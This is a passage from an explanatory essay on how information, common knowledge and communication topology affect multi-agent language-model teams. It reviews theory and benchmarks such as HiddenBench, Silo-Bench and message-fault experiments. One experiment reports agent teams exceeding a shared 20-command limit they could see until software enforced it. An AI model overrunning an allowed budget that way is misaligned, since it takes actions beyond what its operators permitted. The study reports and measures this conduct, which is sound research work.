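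These experiments don't show that the participants worked out what their partner knew. A public signal might trigger cooperation directly, much as the full moon cues corals to release their eggs and sperm at the same time. De Freitas and colleagues therefore asked people about beliefs.

In their first study, participants read about two characters who both knew of an event, such as a car crash. In the public version, the characters saw the event in each other's presence. In an asymmetrical version, one learned of it later without the other knowing. In a reciprocal version, each secretly knew that the other knew. Participants then rated how confident they were that the characters held certain beliefs, from a simple belief about the event to beliefs about beliefs, up to six layers deep.

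In the public version, average confidence was 87.7 per cent for the simple belief, 76.2 per cent for two layers, 74.1 for four and 72.5 for six. Once participants accepted that the characters knew about each other's knowledge, further layers lowered their confidence only slightly. In the other two versions, they were much less willing to attribute the deeper beliefs.

De Freitas and colleagues could test for common knowledge itself only indirectly. They asked participants to choose among three commentators who disagreed about whether the characters had reason to hold a belief with 18 layers. One said yes, one said no, and one said that it was impossible to know. The commentator who said yes received 63.3 per cent of participants' choices in the public version, but also 23.3 per cent in the asymmetrical version, where that answer was wrong. A second study, with animated videos of events such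 as a coffee spill in front of two security guards, gave similar results.

The findings fit Clark and Marshall's view that people infer common knowledge from a suitable basis, such as an event they witness together. They also show that people sometimes assume such a basis where none exists. However, the two studies measured judgements about fictional characters, and the hunting experiments measured decisions without asking about beliefs, so neither shows directly that inferring common knowledge causes people to coordinate.

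### Does anyone need common knowledge?

Abram Demski argues in the Alignment Forum post *Contra Common Knowledge* that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and matters less than theorists think. If anyone has the slightest doubt that a fact is common knowledge, he says, it isn't, and nobody is ever completely free of doubt. He thinks people can still coordinate without it. If messengers get lost only 1 per cent of the time, one general can announce a noon attack and carry it out, and the other can join if he hears of it. Given what the other is doing, neither general has a reason to change his plan.

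Demski also describes a game in which common knowledge harms the players. Two players each name an amount between $0 and $100. Both receive the lower amount, and the player who named it gets a $10 bonus unless they tie. Each player does best by going slightly below the other, so if this is common knowledge, they end up naming $0. Players who can only guess at each other's reasoning may name much higher amounts and earn more. This result depends on the players competing for the bonus, since agents that care only about the team's total would name $100 or just below it.

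Halpern and Moses had already replied to the argument from doubt. They suggest that agents can safely act as if a fact were common knowledge if nothing they will ever observe contradicts that assumption. For example, the agents in a protocol may not start each phase at exactly the same time. But if no message ever arrives in the wrong phase, they will never notice the difference, and a model in which they all start together describes their work well enough. This reasoning doesn't make it safe to ignore lost messages, because a coder that commits its change alone will soon find out that the other coder hasn't committed.

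A commenter on Demski's post objected that the original generals problem requires a plan that is certain to work, so one that usually works doesn't solve it, just as a program that can usually tell whether other programs will stop doesn't solve the halting problem. Demski accepted this as fair. The impossibility proof and his 99 per cent solution are therefore compatible. Which one matters to a team depends on whether it can tolerate an occasional one-sided action.

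The electronic mail game is harder to dismiss, because its agents already reason with probabilities and still fail to coordinate. Demski takes this as a sign that something is wrong with the underlying theory of rationality. People do arrange dinner over messaging apps that display confirmations. One commenter suggested that they stop counting after a few confirmations and treat "five or more" as a single case.

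This would work in the shop game. Suppose each agent switches if its software has sent at least five messages, and neither looks at the exact number. A library agent that sees "five or more" can be 99 per cent sure that the code agent will see it too, because that depends only on whether its own fifth message arrived. Switching is then worth 0.97 points to the library agent, the same as with a single message. The agents would switch together on about 91 per cent of switch nights, since nine messages in a row have to get through first.

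Another commenter replied that this brings back the original problem. If the library agent looked at the exact number and saw five, it would think its last message had probably been lost, though only by a slight margin, and it would keep the old version. A code agent that expected this would become more cautious too, and the same reasoning would then extend to higher numbers. Each agent must therefore rely on the other not to think too precisely, and on the other to rely on it in the same way. The commenter suspected that this requires common knowledge.

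The developer of an agent team can avoid that regress, even if people may not be able to. The developer could add a filter that hides the exact count and shows each agent only whether it has reached five, and could describe the filter in the instructions that both agents receive at the start. Then neither agent could count more precisely than the other expects. A threshold of one would be better still, because the agents would then switch together on 99 per cent of switch nights.

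## Predicting error and cost from who sees what

What agents can observe matters to a developer mainly because it affects how often the team fails and how much its work costs. Banu uses his observation functions to derive four results about these effects, covering errors, hand-offs, parallel work and tools. None of the results requires common knowledge, and the most any of them requires is that one agent know what another knows about its own tools. They are therefore relevant to what the communication topology lets agents observe, but hardly relevant to when common knowledge fails.

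Banu checks his results against a benchmark study by Kim and colleagues (2025), *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. He cites an earlier version with 180 configurations and four benchmarks. The current version has 260 configurations and six benchmarks, and some of its numbers have changed in ways that matter here.

### The benchmark study

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team, built from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. In an independent team, three agents work without communicating and a final step combines their outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three subagents for up to five rounds. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team is a centralised team whose subagents also exchange some messages with each other. All of them had the same tools and prompts and about the same total budget, on average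 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

| Team | Financial analysis | Sequential planning | Office tasks with 16 tools | Average turns | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | baseline | baseline | baseline | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | +57% | −70.0% | −11% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | +80.8% | −50.3% | −1.2% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | +74.5% | −41.5% | +5.6% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
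| Hybrid | +73.1% | −39.1% | −1.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The percentages are changes in the success rate relative to a single agent. Averaged over the four original benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6 per cent of the time, centralised teams 46.3 and independent teams 37.0, so the task mattered far more than the choice between a single agent and a centralised team. The finding that held up best in the study's own statistical checks concerns single-agent performance rather than topology: extra agents help little once a single agent succeeds about 45 per cent of the time.

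### Errors that reach the final result

Suppose a job is split into separate subtasks, one per worker, and any uncorrected error spoils the whole job. If each of n workers errs with probability p, independently of the others, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For three workers with an error rate of 0.1, that is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. If a reviewer catches half of all errors, each worker's effective error rate falls to 0.05, and the job fails with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.143.

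Banu defines error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by that of one worker. He proves that it is at most n without a reviewer and at most n(1 − d) with one, where d is the proportion of errors the reviewer catches. These limits hold even if the workers' errors are related, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Only the exact figure requires the errors to be independent. For example, if each of three workers errs with probability 0.1, the job fails with probability 0.1 when they always err together and 0.3 when no two ever do.

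Banu's argument is weak where it attributes the detection rate d to the hub's wider view. In his proof, the aggregator of the independent team also receives every worker's final output. The hub receives the same outputs plus the original division of the task, and giving the aggregator a copy of the task description would remove that difference. The aggregator can therefore see any contradiction between two outputs as well as the hub can. Banu nevertheless gives the aggregator a detection rate of zero and the hub a positive one. This is an assumption about what the two do with the outputs, and it does not follow from how the agents are connected.

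The way the aggregator combines outputs can matter even more. If all three workers attempt the same question and the aggregator takes the majority answer, the team fails only when at least two workers are wrong. With independent errors at the same rate of 0.1, the probability of failure is 0.028, about a tenth of that in the first calculation, even though the communication links are the same.

Kim and colleagues' factors of 17.2 and 4.4 seem to confirm the hub's advantage, which Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, attribute to the orchestrator catching errors before they spread. Banu claims only that the order of the factors fits his theorem. Their values can't fit it, since three workers can't exceed a factor of 3. The factor of 17.2 also can't be a ratio of failure rates, because single agents failed 53.4 per cent of the time and even a team that always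 failed would reach only 1.87. The actual ratios are about 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralised ones. In the current version, Kim and colleagues call 17.2 and 4.4 "trace-level" factors, estimated from the text of the agents' run records, and define the ratio of error rates separately.

They also report factual errors directly. Independent teams made 4.6 per cent more errors than single agents, while teams with a hub or a debate made 22.7 per cent fewer. Putting these figures into Banu's formula for rare errors would give a d of about 0.26, and the trace-level factors would give 0.74. Neither is a real estimate, but the gap shows how loosely the published numbers constrain the size of the effect.

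The comparison also changes checking and wiring together. The independent team's final step combines outputs without checking them, whereas the orchestrator checks them and has channels back to its subagents, so it can ask them to redo the work. Banu's formula leaves out these return channels by treating every detected error as removed. Debating teams reduced errors without any hub.

A hub may also pass errors on. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models an error spreading through a team like an infection. In the early stages it grows if

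βρ(A) > δ,

where β is the rate at which agents take over an error from a neighbour, δ is the rate at which they recover from one, and ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of the wiring graph's table of links. Only ρ(A) comes from the wiring. For a hub with two-way links to three workers it is √3, about 1.73. The error grows in such a team if the two rates are equal, and dies out if agents recover twice as readily as they take errors over. In the fitted experiments, errors quickly reached the whole of the hub-based teams.

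How many errors a hub catches also depends on its context size and on whether the agents share the same failures. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) notes that N messages of length m must fit into the aggregator's context of size W, so Nm ≤ W. Beyond that limit, another worker can dilute the useful information. The paper also stresses shared failures. If the payment team's reviewer has the same outdated documentation as the coder, it will probably approve the old form of the call, even if it sees the code clearly.

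### What a hand-off costs

Banu's second calculation covers a bug fix in three steps: interpret the failing test, find the cause, and write the patch. Each step takes 100 tokens, so one agent uses 300. Splitting the steps among three agents adds two hand-offs. Banu allows 45 tokens for each, 25 for the message and 20 for reconstructing what it left out, so the total is 300 + 2 × 45 = 390.

The 25 and the 20 are made-up quantities, as he says. What he can prove is that a hand-off never adds information about the result. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Let r be the result of a step, S the sender's full state and M the message as the receiver observes it. Since the message is made from S alone, the data processing inequality gives

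I(M; r) ≤ I(S; r).

If the bug has eight equally likely causes and the debugger has found the right one, its state contains three bits about the cause. A report that narrows the causes to two conveys two of those bits and loses one. A report that names the cause conveys all three, even if it is only a line long. The inequality therefore allows lossless hand-offs, and it doesn't predict how many extra tokens the receiver will use because of a lost bit.

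Banu also assumes that a single agent keeps all its earlier results, but an agent that has to summarise its own history can lose information in the same way.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) models a team as a network without loops in which evidence can enter at any stage. It proves the stronger result that no such team can decide better than an ideal decision maker who sees all the evidence at once. Adding a critic or reviewer can raise this limit only if it brings in a new signal, such as a test result or a database lookup, rather than rereading what the others have read. In the payment team, a reviewer would get a new signal by running the changed code against the new library, but not by only reading the coder's summary.

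Ao and colleagues also calculate the effect of compressing evidence into a message. If the team must give probabilities and is scored by their logarithm, compression lowers the expected score by exactly the amount of information about the right answer that was in the evidence but is missing from the message. All of these results assume an ideal reasoner. A real model overlooks things in its own context, so a second reading of the same evidence may help, and Ao and colleagues accept that using more computation on unchanged evidence can improve results.

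Banu's evidence for the hand-off penalty is the planning benchmark, in which agents craft objects in the game Minecraft. Every kind of team did worse there than a single agent, by 39.1 to 70.1 per cent according to Banu, though the current paper gives the upper figure as 70.0. This result agrees with the penalty, but the details fit it less well. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the material and crafted the wall. The centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although all of them could already see the inventory. Dividing the task this way wastes work even if no information is lost.

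The biggest loss was in the independent teams, which have no hand-offs between agents and so would have no penalty under Banu's formula. It seems fair to reply that an agent that doesn't receive a message loses all the information in it, but the problem would then be missing links between agents rather than the penalty for using them.

A rival explanation, which Kim and Liu themselves give, is that communication used up the token budget that the task needed. A centralised team that spreads 4,800 tokens over 27.7 turns has about 173 per turn, compared with 667 for a single agent. This shortage could harm a team's performance even if every message were perfect.

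### Work that can run in parallel

Dividing the work saves time in a vendor assessment that consists of a legal review, a security review and a cost model, each taking eight minutes. One agent needs 24 minutes for all three, while three agents working in parallel need eight, plus two for a coordinator to assign the work and combine the results, for a total of ten. In general, the team needs as long as the longest subtask takes plus the coordinator's time. If the subtasks took 16, four and four minutes, the same team would need 18.

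This works only if each agent can solve its part from what it observes. Banu also proves that if two global states look the same to a worker but require different solutions, the worker will be wrong in at least one of them, because it has to act the same way in both. For instance, the coder who writes the sending half of the payment code may call the new field "currency" or "currency_code", and the coder who writes the receiving half can't see which. Whichever name the second coder expects, the halves won't match if the first coder chose the other.

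This result follows more directly from who sees what than anything else in the four theorems. It doesn't depend on a detection rate or an assumed cost per message, and a more capable model as the second coder would face the same problem. The developer can solve it by adding a communication channel between the coders or by specifying the name in the instructions that both receive.

As evidence of the gains, Banu cites the financial benchmark, where centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative increase of 80.8 per cent. Subagents could look into regulatory news, company filings and operations separately. But this is an improvement in accuracy, and his formula is about time, as he acknowledges. The benchmark does support the claim that the subtasks were separable, because even independent teams, whose members exchanged nothing, gained 57 per cent.

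### Finding out who holds which tool

In the last example, a software assistant has 18 tools divided equally among three agents. A planner working on a failed build holds six of them. To use one of the other twelve, it must find out which agent has it, pass on the problem and interpret the answer without having seen the work behind it. In the worst case it checks every tool against every agent, which takes 18 × 3 = 54 checks, whereas a single agent with all 18 tools would look through 18 descriptions.

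A directory that lists the holder of each tool removes most of the search, because each tool then needs only one lookup and the number of checks falls back to 18. Banu acknowledges this and attributes the extra factor to decentralised discovery. The twelve remote tools still require the work of delegating and interpreting, and somebody has to keep the directory up to date. The directory doesn't change the communication links between the agents, so the saving comes entirely from what the planner has been told about the team.

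The comparison with published results is weakest here. Banu assumes the office benchmark's 16 tools were split among three agents, about five each. Kim and colleagues describe identical tool interfaces for all architectures, so the split is his addition. The decentralised teams, which should have the most trouble finding tools with such a split, were the only ones to beat a single agent.

He also relies on a coefficient from the study's regression that links tool count to efficiency (the success rate divided by the relative number of turns). It was −0.267 in the version he cites and is −0.096 now. It is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.205) once the analysis accounts for similarity among results on the same benchmark. A negative coefficient also subtracts the most from the most efficient system, the single agent. In a worked example from an earlier version, the single agent loses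 2.46 points on a 16-tool task and the hybrid team loses only 0.39, so it is hard to read the coefficient as a penalty on teams.

### How much the agreement is worth

Banu writes that the correspondence "formalizes known design intuitions rather than providing independent empirical validation". The results were published before his preprint, and he matches only their direction: checking catches errors, needless hand-offs hurt performance, and separable work benefits from more agents. Most developers would have predicted these effects without using observation functions.

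Kim and colleagues' later tests suggest that even whether an independent team beats a single agent can depend on the model. On a web-browsing benchmark of 100 questions, a team of GPT-5.2 agents scored 35 per cent and a single agent 45. The team did better with Gemini 3 Pro, by 40 to 36, and with Gemini 3 Flash, by 36 to 34. These two gaps are small enough that they may be chance, but the results still don't support a rule based on topology alone.

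A developer who wants numerical predictions has to measure how the agents behave. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses individual agents' responses to estimate how far errors will spread through the whole system. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation between predicted and observed spread ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the average prediction error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. The predictions were good in some areas and poor in others, and they tended to be better where the underlying model answered more questions correctly by itself.

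Testing the effect of communication topology would require a different kind of experiment, in which only the channels differ. The independent team's final step would need the same checking instructions, model and budget as the orchestrator. A better experiment would also control which agent holds which fact, then open or close a single channel.

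## Experiments that divide information or break links

Some experimenters decide beforehand which agent holds which fact, or break a single channel and leave the rest intact. When a team fails under these conditions, they can often tell whether no agent had observed the fact the team needed, an agent had observed it but not passed it on, or the agent that acted had it but did not use it.

### States that no agent can tell apart

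Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, a preprint from the company Tote AI, gives an exact condition for when a team of sensible agents must sometimes fail. Let C(x) be the set of actions that are valid in global state x, and Ω(x) what the decision-maker observes there. A rule that always picks a valid action exists if and only if, for every observation y,

the sets C(x) of all states x with Ω(x) = y have at least one action in common.

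The first half of the proof is Banu's argument that a worker has to act the same way in states that look alike. Conversely, if for each observation all the states that produce it share a valid action, the rule can pick that action.

Comparing states two at a time, as Banu does, is not always enough. Suppose three look-alike states allow the actions {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}. Any two of them share an action, but no action is valid in all three. An agent that picks a, b or c at random will be right two-thirds of the time. If no two of k look-alike states share a valid action, no method can guarantee a success rate above 1/k.

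Ω can also stand for the pooled observations of a whole team. If the condition fails for these pooled observations, the team will do the wrong thing in at least one state, even if every agent acts reasonably on what it sees. Heng proves, much as Ao and colleagues did, that discussion without new observations does not help. Discussion can turn distributed knowledge of an outside fact into individual knowledge, but it cannot create distributed knowledge the team lacks.

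Heng tested the model GPT-6 Sol on 40 logs of 60 events each. In every log, three teams commit, revert or reapply changes to a shared setting, and the model must name the version now in force. Each log came in two forms, one complete and one with the last event hidden. Hiding that event left three possible answers.

| What the model could use | Correct with the event visible | Correct with the event hidden |
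|---|---|---|
| The log, with low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| The log, with a planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| The log, with a majority vote over five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| A tool that could not read the hidden event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| A tool that could read any event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| A sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

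When the event was hidden and the models got no new information, no score was significantly above one third. On 80 new logs, Claude Opus 5.5 got between 13 and 21 right without seeing the event, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 got at most 6. In 76 cases, Haiku named the version in force before the hidden event. Both models got all 80 right when they were told the current version.

The low scores are expected, since the theorem rules out doing better except by luck. The sentence naming the version reveals the answer, so the tool that could read any event is a better test, because the model had to look up the event and work out its effect.

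### Facts that the team holds but does not pool

In a hidden profile task, which comes from social psychology, a group has all the information it needs between its members. The facts that everyone shares favour a wrong option, while the facts that only single members hold point to the right one. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted this into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models.

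In one task, four agents must decide where to evacuate a village. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel to East Town, and a driveway and walking trails to North Hill. They also know that both towns are ready for evacuees, whereas North Hill offers only a school without privacy and a mudslide has blocked its trails. Each agent has one further fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
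- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A fire has blocked the truck.

The first two facts together mean that the bridge will flood, and the last two mean that the tunnel is blocked, so only the driveway to North Hill is left. No agent can work this out from its own facts, but the group has distributed knowledge of it.

The agents vote, discuss the choice over several rounds and vote again. Each agent sees what the others say, but none is told that their facts differ. For comparison, Li and colleagues gave a single agent all the facts and had it vote without discussion. They ran every task ten times with each of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta.

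When the facts were divided among agents, 30.1 per cent of the votes after discussion were correct, which is no better than choosing at random among three options. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 per cent of the time. The best team, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1 per cent, while a single agent using the same model scored 98.1 per cent with all the facts. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower with divided facts than with all the facts.

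The channels were open throughout, so if each agent had stated its extra fact in the discussion, all four facts would have become mutual knowledge. A wrong vote doesn't show whether the agents failed to share their facts, because an agent may also have read the facts and drawn the wrong conclusion.

Li and colleagues separated these explanations in further runs with GPT-4.1 on three of the tasks.

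| Condition | Correct votes |
|---|---|
| Divided facts, before discussion | 0.8% |
| Divided facts, after ordinary discussion | 23.3% |
| A secretary summarises the discussion each round | 10.0% |
| The prompt says that agents may hold different facts | 36.7% |
| The prompt tells agents to share everything | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents argues against the others | 49.2% |
| Every agent must disclose all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |
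| One agent with all the facts, without discussion | 73.3% |

Forced disclosure nearly removed the problem, so these agents could use the facts once they saw them. They did better than a single agent that had all the facts from the start, which suggests that discussion is useful once the evidence has been shared. The secretary didn't help because it could summarise only what the agents had already said. More rounds didn't help either. Accuracy was 10.8 per cent after five rounds, 23.3 per cent after fifteen and 13.3 per cent after twenty.

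The reason the agents kept facts back is less clear. Li and colleagues think the agents fail to consider what others might know and haven't yet said. But the standard prompt also asked for replies of only one or two sentences, which may explain some of the gap between telling agents to share everything and making them do it. An agent may also leave out a fact that looks unimportant alone, such as the position of a supply truck. Direct tests of whether models track what others know are better suited to settling the question.

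Some of the contrast comes from how the benchmark was built. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that the model usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only some. This screening took place before any discussion, so it did not determine how much discussion would help. People also had difficulty. In 24 groups of four, discussion raised accuracy from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent, while people with all the facts reached 60.4 per cent.

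Larger groups seemed to gain less from talking. Discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one in groups of seven. But the larger sizes had only five tasks each, and groups of six gained more than groups of five.

### Matches that agree in pairs and conflict as a whole

A team can also overlook a conflict when each member does its own part well but nobody is assigned to check the whole. Heng had GPT-6 Sol match terms between several vocabularies used to describe academic conferences. Even when each match looks correct, a chain of matches can start at one term in the first vocabulary, pass through the second and third, and return to a different term in the first, merging two terms that were meant to be distinct. In public data from matching programs, such chains merged "author" with "author of paper".

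An agent that saw all the vocabularies left no such conflict in any of 40 tasks. When separate agents each matched one pair of vocabularies and the software merged their results, conflicts remained in nine tasks. Checking each pair separately missed all nine conflicts because each spanned more than one pair, but checking the whole network found them. To repair them, every agent along a faulty chain dropped its own match. The team therefore deleted 47 matches to resolve nine conflicts, and the average quality score fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

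The agents in this experiment could not talk to each other, so they could not pool what they saw. The merged file contained everything needed to find the conflicts, so the team needed only one component that read the whole file. In the payment team, the planner and coder might agree on what a field name means, and so might the coder and reviewer, while the planner and reviewer use that name for different things.

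### Collecting pieces from up to a hundred agents

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 computing tasks that, unlike hidden profile tasks, are not designed to mislead agents. Each agent receives an equal share of the data, and every agent must submit the answer for the whole dataset. The easiest tasks resemble finding the largest number, which one agent can do by collecting a result from each of the others. Running totals require information from neighbouring agents, and sorting the whole list may require every agent to hear from every other agent.

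Each team had between two and 100 members, all using the same model. Members could write to individual teammates, broadcast to the whole team or share files. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents gave the correct answer 36.9 per cent of the time on average, GPT-OSS-120B agents 16.9 per cent and Qwen3-Next-80B agents 8.2 per cent.

For comparison, a single agent received all the data. These are the success rates for GPT-OSS-120B, with the single agent's first:

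| Team size | Collecting results | Using neighbours' results | Reorganising all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.7% and 82.0% | 90.0% and 62.0% | 80.0% and 41.0% |
| 10 | 76.7% and 51.3% | 73.3% and 22.0% | 60.0% and 9.0% |
| 50 | 33.3% and 18.0% | 30.0% and 6.0% | 26.7% and 0.0% |

The amount of data grew with the team, so the single agent also got worse. At a team size of 50, it failed most tasks even with all the data in its context, and dividing the data among agents caused even more failures.

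The broadcasts in Silo-Bench came close to meeting the conditions for common knowledge. The agents worked in rounds, and all of them could read a broadcast at the start of the next round. If the lack of common knowledge had been the main obstacle, broadcasting should have helped considerably. DeepSeek agents did slightly better with broadcasts (40.4 per cent) than with individual messages (38.9 per cent). The other two models did worse with broadcasts, scoring 14.4 per cent compared with 20.3 for one and 4.5 per cent compared with 10.5 for the other.

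Liu and colleagues then classified the logs of about 300 runs, roughly half of which had succeeded. In 112 runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough of the others. One agent had contacted 28 of the 100 agents and answered 208 when the correct result was 114. In 90 runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 86 an agent received all the data but miscalculated, in one case by 1. Some runs had more than one of these faults.

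Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail when they combine what they have gathered. Their counts support only part of this, because the most common fault was stopping too early, which leaves an agent without data it could have asked for. They also note that DeepSeek agents earned 88.0 per cent in partial credit on the easiest tasks but were fully correct only 62.0 per cent of the time. However, those tasks give partial credit for answers close to the right one, and an agent that has added up 95 of 100 shares may come close without having all the data.

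In Silo-Bench, any agent can reach any other directly. In a sparser network, an agent may run out of rounds before the information arrives. *AgentsNet* (2025) takes this into account by using five problems from distributed computing with known lower limits on the number of rounds needed to solve them. Its networks include some with hubs and some that link mainly nearby agents. The limit for choosing a leader or agreeing on a value grows with the network's diameter, which is the number of links between the two agents furthest apart. The limit for giving neighbours different colours grows so slowly with the number of agents that it hardly matters in practice.

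### Faults in a single message

In the experiments so far, every message that an agent sent arrived intact. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, deliberately lost, delayed or altered messages in more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, which included web shopping, office work and software repair. They used DeepSeek V4 Flash and two Qwen models in three kinds of team:

- In the sequential team, a planner sends a request to a worker. The worker passes its evidence to a verifier, which reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
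- In the hierarchical team, one supervisor gives the worker its task, checks the evidence and decides.
- The flat team is the sequential team with an extra wire from the worker straight to the deciding agent.

With faults, the "flat" team succeeded in 53.0 per cent of runs, the sequential team in 3.3 and the hierarchical team in 3.2. The "flat" team was a pipeline with one bypass, so this result is not strong support for flat organisations.

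The advantage also depended on where the fault occurred. If the worker's evidence got lost on its way to the verifier, the flat team's success rate was 66.5 percentage points above the sequential team's. If the request to the worker or the result of a tool call got lost instead, the difference was under one point, because the worker had nothing useful to send over either link. Five of the six kinds of fault in the main comparison affected the worker's evidence, so the average of 53 per cent depends on that mix of faults.

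The scoring rule also contributed to the other teams' very low scores. For some tasks, Zhou and colleagues counted a run as a success only if the evidence that the final agent received supported its answer. One run with a correct answer counted as a failure because three items of evidence were missing.

An extra channel helps only if the fault doesn't reach it. In a smaller test, corrupting the first hand-off made all 18 sequential runs fail but none of the 18 flat runs. When the corruption affected every path, all the flat runs failed too. This fits the rule from the logic of networks that only a set of channels that together cut off the receiver can keep a fact from it.

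A team can also recover by observing the world again. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 DeepSeek runs on website administration tasks in which the worker lost the result of a tool call. In 82, the worker later obtained another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the evidence was instead lost on its way to the verifier, after the worker had finished, none of the 110 matching runs made another tool call, and the sequential and hierarchical teams always failed. Across a matched set of faults, switching to another model rescued at most 4.5 per cent of failed runs, while switching to the flat team rescued 19.3 to 27.0 per cent.

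Agents often didn't notice that a message had lost part of its content. Among failures with complete records, 76.2 per cent of those caused by partial messages gave no immediate sign, while those caused by the loss of the whole hand-off always did. An agent that expects a message can observe that it hasn't arrived, but a shortened message may look complete. To detect the loss, the agent needs to know what a complete message must contain. In another small test, having agents check for the required evidence and request anything missing raised success after partial delivery from 55.6 to 100 per cent.

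### More links spread errors too

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests how adding links between agents affects wrong answers as well as right ones. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, in networks ranging from a chain to one that connected every agent to every other.

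Shen and colleagues took 500 questions that the team normally got right, made one agent give a wrong answer, and recorded how often the team's answer became wrong. They took another 500 that the team normally got wrong, gave one agent the right answer, and recorded how often the team adopted it. On their measure of influence, a wrong answer had up to 19 per cent less effect in the chain than in the full network, and a right answer had 10.5 per cent more effect in the full network than in the chain.

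These percentages understate how much more often the team's answer changed in the full network than in the chain. The measure divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links, and agents have five links in the full network but only one or two in the chain. Overall accuracy was highest at a medium density, and two published methods for choosing which links to keep did no better than random networks of that density.

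Shen and colleagues gave every agent the same question, so their experiment tests influence, not the pooling of facts. The formal models of message passing assume that messages are true, so another link can only add knowledge. In this experiment, the receiving agent had to judge whether a neighbour's answer was right, and each link made both right and wrong answers harder to ignore. The best density of links probably depends on how well the model makes that judgement. The experiment used GPT-3.5, an old model, and a model that rejects more wrong answers could benefit from more links.

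### Information in view but not used

Letting agents see the relevant fact directly may still not be enough. Heng gave teams of GPT-6 Sol agents a task with a limit of 20 commands shared by the planner, executor and verifier. Ordinary teams issued between 57 and 72 commands in each of five runs. When the agents could see a live count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still exceeded the limit. Software that refused the 21st command stopped every team at 20 without reducing average progress on the task. Separate quotas of 14 commands for the executor and six for the verifier also worked.

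Heng says this happened because no agent owned the shared limit. Two agents that both see one command left may each use it, so the total can exceed the limit even if neither makes a mistake. That could explain an excess of one or two commands, but hardly nine. The agents had the information they needed to stop but kept going. With only five runs per condition, the size of the effect is uncertain.

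The experiments can be sorted by where the missing information was and what made it available or enforced its use.

| Failure | Where the information was | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden event in a log | With no agent | A tool that could read the event |
| Misleading shared facts | Divided among agents that could talk | Forced disclosure |
| Conflicting vocabulary matches | Divided among agents that could not talk | A check of the merged result |
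| Early answers in Silo-Bench | With agents not yet heard from | No remedy tested |
| Wrong calculations in Silo-Bench | With the agent that answered | No remedy tested |
| Lost evidence | With the worker | A second path or a new request |
| Exceeded command limit | In view of the whole team | Software that enforced the limit |

The hidden event was the only case in which no agent could get the information. In the other cases the team had it, though the communication topology or a fault sometimes kept it from the agent that needed it. Forced disclosure gives the clearest evidence that agents failed to pass information on, and the calculation errors and exceeded limits give the clearest evidence that they failed to use it.

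None of these experiments tests common knowledge directly. An agent in the evacuation task can vote for North Hill once it knows the four extra facts, whether or not it knows that the others know them. A direct test would need a task like Rubinstein's electronic mail game, in which an agent that knows the right action still loses by taking it alone. The experimenter could then give every agent the same facts and vary only whether the agents receive them in private messages or see one another receive them.

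## Whether language-model agents track what others know

Li and colleagues suspected that the agents in HiddenBench kept facts to themselves because they didn't consider what their teammates had yet to hear. The logic of knowledge rules out such mistakes by assuming that every agent reasons perfectly about the world and about the other agents. Only experiments can show how closely language models meet that assumption.

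### Perfect reasoners

An agent in this logic knows everything that follows from its observations, however hard that is to work out. So an agent that sees a 600-digit number knows the number's prime factors, because they are the same in every state where it sees that number. Philosophers call this idealisation logical omniscience.

Suppose the coder's context contains release notes stating that version 5 of the payment library requires a currency. Thousands of words later, it contains a configuration file that sets the shop's library to version 5. In the logical sense, the coder knows that the old call will fail. A language model in its place might still write the old call. It might overlook one of the passages, fail to connect them, or falsely believe that the old form still works, perhaps because most of its training code used that form. The logic of knowledge cannot represent a false belief,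 since only true things can be known. A logic of belief allows false beliefs, but the usual versions still assume that agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs.

The impossibility results hold however well an agent reasons, but the positive results depend on its reasoning. A broadcast that would give perfect reasoners common knowledge may leave a language-model agent unaware that the others heard it.

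An agent can also learn less from its teammates' statements if it doubts their reasoning. In the muddy children puzzle, Alice learns from Bob's "no" only because she is sure he would have said "yes" if he could have worked out the answer. If Bob sometimes misses an inference, she can't tell whether his "no" means that he sees mud on her or that he didn't think hard enough.

### Choosing the same word

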